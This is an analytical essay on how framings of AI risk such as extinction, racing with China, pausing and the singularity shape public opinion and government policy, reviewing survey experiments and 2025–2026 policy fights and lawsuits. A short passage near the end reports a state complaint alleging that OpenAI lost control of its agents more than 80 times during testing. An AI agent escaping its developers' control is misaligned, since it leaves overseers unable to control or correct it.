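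Warnings about extinction could distract individual readers, making them worry less about biased software or lost jobs. They could also lead newspapers, funders and legislators to spend limited time and money on the wrong danger. A survey experiment can test only the effect on individuals.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three framing experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 3,000 participants, half of them British, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they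 would differ in subject but not in tone.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Question about present harms | Scale | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is AI of causing them? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
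| How likely are they within ten years? | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How great would their impact be? | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It is evidence against the distraction claim, because people who read about extinction took present harms slightly more seriously. The fall of 0.42 in expected impact fits the critics' prediction, but it narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June's larger sample. The June results are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, so any such distraction is probably very small.

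In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

These results answer the claim about individuals fairly well, at least for a single reading. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could give every one a high score, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures can pass only a limited number of bills each year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The Lords were worried about policymakers, and a survey of the public cannot test that concern.

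### From concern to action

A message can convince people that AI is dangerous without getting them to do anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines which messages would lead to action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation and want to mobilise the public in favour of regulating AI. In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

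Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages, drawn at random, and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message came up about three times per person on average. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was second to last in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

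This method forces people to choose, which is useful to a campaigner who can afford only one advertisement. But some theme always ranks last, even if every message is persuasive. The test had no control group that saw no messages, so the result can't show that talk of extinction fails to persuade people or puts them off. Each theme also depended on only three messages. One mental-health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the theme's score. Without it, people would have picked mental-health messages as the best about as often as the worst. Extinction might also have scored differently with three other messages.

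The respondents were also guessing what would make them act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue. They thought it was up to them to retrain. So even the winning theme might produce few letters to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger with no precedent. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. They advise campaigning on jobs and children, in the hope that the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety testing, will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that such a campaign might get no further than parental controls for chatbots.

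Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 and gave them a real petition to sign. About 3,300 read no statement, and the rest read one of three versions of a three-paragraph statement from a fictional politician. The optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they paid it more attention than most political speeches receive.

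Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 percent said they would sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows how much each statement changed those figures.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
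| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people want more from government but did not make them more willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise, but this is clear only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The statements also brought voters' views closer together, because pessimism mainly affected people who had been optimistic, and optimism affected those who had been pessimistic. The imaginary politician had no party, and messages with a party label might not have this effect.

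At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link to the petition they had chosen on Change.org. About 43 percent of the whole sample had said they would sign, but only about 3 percent did. The researchers couldn't match signatures to statements, so they couldn't tell whether any message narrowed this gap. The gap is still a reason to be careful with Trippenbach's rankings, which depend entirely on what people said would persuade them.

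Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again in December and January. By then, the statements had no detectable effect on policy preferences. The second sample was much smaller, however, so some effect may have remained undetected. If the four groups were about equal in size, chance could shift the difference between any two of them by about five points in either direction. An effect of 6.7 points that had fallen by half would probably have gone unnoticed.

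### "Race", "pause" and "singularity"

None of these experiments compared the words people use to argue about the speed of AI progress. In one experiment, researchers gave 1,200 Americans fearful, hopeful or mixed messages about AI's existential risk, then asked about a pause. Fearful messages raised people's sense of danger the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hopeful messages raised support for regulation the most, partly by persuading people that it could work. The word "pause" appeared only in the question, so the experiment can't show whether more people would have supported the same policy if it had been called "pacing".

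Polls can't fill the gap. Swartz's question about stricter rules mentioned that China might take the lead, but there was no second version that left China out, so nobody can tell how much mentioning it affected people's answers.

The most recent large project, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), tested short messages on a different subject, namely how AI works and how it can amplify society's biases. The researchers compared 7,867 American adults who read these messages with people who read nothing, and scored everyone's understanding of AI and support for policies to prevent harm on 100-point scales. In a pilot of one-sentence definitions of AI, 21 percent of the 250 participants said that reading one had changed their understanding. The two best definitions made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. One of them described AI only as a computer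 process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data.

In May 2026, the FrameWorks Institute advised communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms. That may be good advice about bias, but it offers little guidance on whether to call for a pause. The survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so even the last participants had known ChatGPT for only about four months. The team also counted a message as effective if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time. About one in twenty messages with no effect will pass that test, which matters when researchers test many messages.

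An experiment on the word "singularity" would be easy to design. Researchers could give everyone the same paragraph about AI that improves its own successors, but call this "the singularity" for one group and "automated AI research" for the other. They could then ask both groups whether companies should slow down, whether slowing down is possible, and what they thought the paragraph meant. The second question would test whether the word makes the outcome feel inevitable, as critics of Altman's language suspect. The third would show whether readers pictured Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines or *Terminator*.

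A test of the race image would need a control group that reads about Chinese and American AI without any mention of a race. Zhang and Dafoe's experiment had no such group. Offering respondents an agreement in which both countries slow down would also help, since some people may support racing only because they assume China will never stop.

### Why the results differ

The experiments used different questions and scales, which makes their effects look more varied than they are. The table shows the effect of each warning divided by the full range of its scale.

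| Warning | Date | What it changed | Effect | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | March 2020 | Support for AI | −0.09, within chance | 2% |
| Five headlines with opening lines | February and June 2024 | Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | +0.25 to +0.28 | 6 to 7% |
| Mock article of about 400 words | May 2024 | Support for developing AI further | −0.67 | 11% |
| Three-paragraph political statement | October and November 2024 | Demand for political intervention | +6.7 points | 7% |

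Longer texts seem to shift opinion more than a single sentence does, but the questions also differ, so length may not be the reason. On a yes-or-no question, a shift of 7 percent of the scale means about one person in fifteen changes sides. That could decide a close vote if it lasted, but it is much smaller than the 22-point gap between the parties in AP-NORC's September poll.

There is little evidence for the common expectation that opposing frames cancel out when people hear both sides, as they do in real debates. In Bingaman's experiment, people who read both sentences averaged 2.55, too close to the other groups to support any conclusion. Obozintsev (2018), in *From Skynet to Siri*, had earlier given students articles with the same two frames. The article that combined them produced stronger positive emotions but had no other detectable effect.

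Warnings may affect opinion more than promises do. In the May 2024 experiment, the article about risks changed support nearly three times as much as the one about benefits. Battiston's balanced statement increased demand for intervention by 4 points, about twice the average of the optimistic and pessimistic effects. That statement also included a promise to protect workers, though, which may have prompted people to ask for protection. If warnings do have more effect, a debate that gives both sides equal time will still leave people more cautious.

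Reading one text in an experiment is also a poor approximation of following the news for years. Brewer et al. (2022) studied people's actual news habits and found that their use of technology news predicted how their support for AI changed. Unlike in an experiment, though, these people chose their own news, and those who seek out technology news differ from others in many ways that could explain the change.

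Experiments can also miss a frame's influence because participants have already seen it in years of coverage. Someone who has read a hundred articles about the AI race may not react to one more, even if the first hundred shaped their whole view. Hou and colleagues also point out that an effect too small to detect in one session could matter if people meet the same language repeatedly. A null result is therefore good evidence about the effect of one more article or speech but weak evidence about the effect of the language as a whole.

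Finally, almost all the participants answered before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which may have made warnings of catastrophe easier to believe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups and dial tests, in which people turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen. The researchers had planned to move from everyday worries about AI to catastrophe, but they found that listeners needed a real example of harm before catastrophe seemed plausible, and that hearing about Hugging Face "made a real difference".

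The story also led participants to talk about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek*, perhaps because the script had mentioned science fiction. Engagious did not assign people to different versions at random, so its impression that the example worked still needs testing. But that impression fits one explanation Trippenbach and colleagues gave for why existential risk did poorly in October 2025, which was that the danger resembled nothing people had experienced. Running the same eighteen messages again would show whether existential risk still comes last.

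## Whether the language has changed policy

Framing experiments measure how texts affect members of the public. But a small number of officials make most decisions about AI, and researchers can't randomly assign them to hear different arguments. To find out whether language has changed policy, researchers have to look at particular decisions.

A frame probably influenced a decision if officials used it in their own speeches and orders, had come across it before they decided, and if it explains their decision better than events, money or their existing interests do. Documents and dates can often establish the first two. Ruling out the other explanations is much harder, because politicians may choose a justification after making up their minds. Comparisons help most, for instance between two governments that used the same frame and did different things.

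### After the 2023 letter

No government imposed the moratorium that the Future of Life Institute asked for in March 2023. But President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened an international summit on existential risks from AI. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at the same risks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the summit and the bill as signs that fears of these risks were playing a growing part in policy debates.

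Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) shows little influence from the letter. It opens with a list of dangers that includes fraud, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. Many people had those worries before the letter appeared, and the list does not include losing control of AI.

Sunak's summit is a better candidate, because it dealt with the danger the letter had publicised. But he had other reasons to act. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The letter may have helped put loss of control on the agenda, but no government adopted its remedy.

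### "Winning the race" in 2025

Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office. Weeks later, Vance told the Paris summit that the future would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The AI Action Plan followed in July with more than 90 federal policy actions, according to CIO Dive, and Trump declared that "America is the country that started the AI race" and that it would win. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists three orders he signed to accompany the plan, which were meant to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI and keep "woke AI" out of the federal government.

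Officials had used the race image for years, so it doesn't easily explain why policy changed under Trump. Biden's staff had privately made beating China their first priority, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes his farewell address of January 2025, in which he said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. Yet Biden had asked developers for safety evaluations, and Trump ended that policy. Both presidents believed in the race, so something else must explain the difference, most obviously Trump's dislike of regulation.

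Faster permits for data centres fit the image of a race well, but some of the measures, such as a ban on buying politically biased AI, have little to do with beating China. Rendall and colleagues point to two decisions that seem odd for a government determined to win: the repeated loosening of controls on chip exports and the dismissal of most federal employees working on AI. AGORA's summary of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan*, also lists research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), safety evaluations and biosecurity, all of which many advocates of a pause would welcome. The image of a race can be used to justify all of this, so it did not determine much of it, though it probably made the package easier to defend.

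Industry wanted much of the policy it got. In May 2025 Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The administration later planned to take each state's AI rules into account when awarding federal funding, and Frazier describes a Justice Department task force set up to challenge state laws that interfered with AI development. The department also joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Such a law has little bearing on whether America or China builds the most capable model, so xAI's interests explain the department's intervention at least as well as the race does.

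### How legislators use the image

By January 2026, Congress talked about the AI race so routinely that Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained about it at a hearing. "I worry to some degree that we just keep saying it," he said, and he asked what strategies lay behind the words (Roll Call, 2026). According to a fuller copy of the story on ArcaMax, legislators use the race to justify very different policies.

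Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said the United States was on the verge of losing the AI race and pointed to China's new coal-fired power stations. At a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should reach the public "until we know it's safe", quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General blamed the harms of ChatGPT on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race".

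*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), one of several systematic studies of legislators' language, analyses six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. It identifies an "AI nationalism" that ties the technology to American business, innovation and democracy, and argues that this view leaves little room for criticism. The hearings took place before Trump returned to office, which is more evidence that the 2025 policies did not need a new way of framing AI.

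*What Washington Says About AGI* scores members of Congress from 0 (never connects AI with China) to 100 (cites China as the only motive). Most members had China in mind when they spoke about AI, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to cite it as their only motive. Only about 20 members, or 4 percent of Congress, seemed to take AGI seriously. Elsewhere, legislators often discuss AI in terms of jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) collected 19,411 speeches that might concern AI from 33 parliaments and found that 5,317 of them, about 27 percent, dealt with AI and work. Most party families favoured adopting AI.

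Counting speeches shows which frames legislators prefer, but not whether a frame has ever changed a vote, because legislators who already oppose regulation have good reason to mention China anyway.

### Washington's change of direction in May 2026

The sequence of events suggests what caused the shift that Frazier described on 12 May.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About March | The Pentagon declares Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in effect blacklisting it |
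| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and restricts it to chosen partners |
| Late April | The White House works on guidance that would let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the blacklisting |
| 5 May | The Commerce Department announces agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity |
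| 2 June | Trump signs a revised version |

AI's capabilities changed between March and May, but nobody had found a more persuasive way to talk about it. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the order to Mythos, which alarmed officials enough that Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting of financial executives. The White House's attempt to get around its own blacklisting suggests that officials wanted Anthropic's model even while they distrusted the company.

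Officials did much less than they discussed. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a process like the one for approving new medicines, but it never became policy. According to Tech Policy Press, the testing agreements were voluntary, and the government deleted the details from its website within days. Tech Policy Press also describes a dispute between the Commerce Department and the spy agencies over who should evaluate models.

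The draft order was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that it mostly told agencies to protect their own computers. Developers could choose to let the government examine powerful models before release, and a clause ruled out any mandatory licence. The White House still cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already in the air.

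Sacks had called Trump that morning. He reportedly argued that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Zuckerberg and Musk had also spoken to the president since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump then told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

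This is the best evidence that race framing has influenced a decision. An adviser used it, the president acted within hours, and he gave it as his reason. But there are other explanations. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "something doomers wanted". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, according to some sources, several chief executives couldn't attend the signing. Who made the argument also mattered. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory, without success. They were loyal to Trump too, but apparently couldn't reach him at the right moment as Sacks could.

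The effect was also small. Trump signed the order twelve days later, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is largely the same as the leaked draft. The main change was a cut from 90 days to 30 in how long the government could see a model before its developer shared it with other partners. There was a practical case for a shorter period, since one critic had noted that companies once released six models within three months. So the race argument may have delayed a voluntary scheme by less than two weeks and shortened one part of it. Two weeks after announcing the end of the old debate, Frazier wrote with Rozenshtein that voluntary measures were the most this administration would accept.

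### Washington's answer to pacing

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, rejected the antitrust waiver Amodei had asked for in September. In a Bloomberg interview reported by the Chinese news site iFeng, he said that making products safe was a basic duty, and that companies should not demand exemptions from antitrust or liability law in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he preferred to let the threat of lawsuits discipline them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later dismissed the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators as "moat-digging". Officials were by then using the same image as critics who thought the companies wanted protection from competitors.

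Yet Sacks also called transparency and auditing standards a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent, which is close to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators. Sacks could accept such standards as ordinary product safety while rejecting a slowdown, so a policy that fails when described one way can later win support when described another way.

### Talks with China and a British proposal

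Amodei's essay probably did not cause the talks between the United States and China, because Frazier had already cited a report in May that the two governments might begin regular conversations about the risks of AI models. The essay may have made the subject more urgent. Two days after it appeared, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting. After that September summit, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on what Axios called "super intelligence".

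When Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

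In September, Trump had wanted AI left "exactly where it is", so his language had changed. The cause is harder to identify. Between the two meetings, companies and reporters had disclosed further incidents, and Trump's party had lost control of Congress to Democrats who wanted regulation. He may also have wanted an agreement to announce. Neither leader promised to slow anything down, and a country could keep humans in charge of its weapons while developing AI as fast as it liked.

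The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to using the language of an intelligence explosion. In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". Countries that joined would commit to human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

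Burnham was repeating a warning that scientists and company leaders had spent months publicising, so their language probably influenced his. So far, he has changed Britain's public position more than its legal requirements. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for an AI bill, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham thought international principles should come first. That order makes sense if a national law would only push development abroad, but it also gave him a reason to postpone legislation while warning of an imminent danger.

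### Executives' warnings in court

Lawyers have used company leaders' words more directly. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new frontier models. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful business practices. The five practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

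Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack on Hugging Face and then quotes the defendants. In 2015 Altman said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

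The quotations help the nonprofits argue that the companies knew of the danger and carried on, which is useful in a case about recklessness but doesn't show that training a model is illegal. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that, to show illegality, the nonprofits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also say the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work, which matters because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. No court had ruled on these claims when the suit was filed, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry based on one person's estimate of a 25 percent chance of a bad outcome and a 75 percent chance of a good one.

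Another lawsuit challenges company leaders' calls for restraint. In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for "publicly agreeing to 'pace the frontier'", in the words of Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They claim the leaders' endorsements of Amodei's essay amount to an illegal agreement to limit competition. Executives who warn of danger can therefore be sued both for going ahead and for proposing to slow down with rivals. If either case succeeds, lawyers will probably advise executives to say less, and the public will learn less about what executives fear.

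California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the company's conduct rather than on predictions about AI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta rejects "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the Hugging Face attack the foreseeable result of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This framing has a clear legal purpose, since it blames a company that a court can order to change its behaviour.

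### Money

Both sides of the argument have money behind them. The Future of Life Institute has received more than $600 million for its work on existential risk, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Investors including Andreessen's firm backed Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation and began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. These were early sums, and CSIS described political groups spending millions on the midterm elections.

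*White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) gives an estimate of $1.2 billion for AI lobbying in 2026. That seems high, given that all industries together spent about $4.4 billion on federal lobbying in 2024. The estimate may include organisations' entire lobbying budgets whenever AI was one of their subjects.

Companies don't always lobby for what their warnings imply. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses firms of fighting to weaken or block safeguards while warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Governments also have an economic interest in AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Martin cited a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 percent of US output in 2027. A president who fears a recession therefore has reason to oppose a slowdown in AI development, even if race language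 doesn't influence him.

The influence of money is hard to separate from the influence of language because much of the money pays for messages, such as advertisements about beating China. To do so, researchers would need to compare equally funded campaigns that used different arguments, or campaigns that made the same argument with and without funding.

### Did events do the work?

New capabilities and incidents explain why governments took up AI safety in 2026 better than any change in language does. Warnings about losing control were already prominent in 2023. Amodei recalled in June 2026 that most policymakers had been hard to convince when AI looked like an ordinary consumer product, and he credited Mythos with making AI's power undeniable. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but officials who had spent a year dismantling safety rules did begin to discuss reviewing models within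 weeks of Mythos's announcement.

Events do not explain what governments chose to do, however. Mythos was just as capable on 2 June as it had been in early May, yet the White House went from considering a formal review of new models to a voluntary one, and then cut the early-access period by two thirds. Arguments, interests and personal access must therefore account for the retreat. Race framing was one of those arguments, but nobody outside the conversations can say how much it contributed.

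Politicians also responded to the Hugging Face attack in very different ways. California sued the company, Sanders proposed a ban, and the White House told companies to police themselves. They already disagreed about regulation, and each chose a description of the attack that suited their remedy. Earlier warnings may still have mattered by giving politicians a ready explanation when something went wrong. Without years of talk about losing control of AI, more people might have seen the attack as Bonta does, as an ordinary computer security failure at a careless company.
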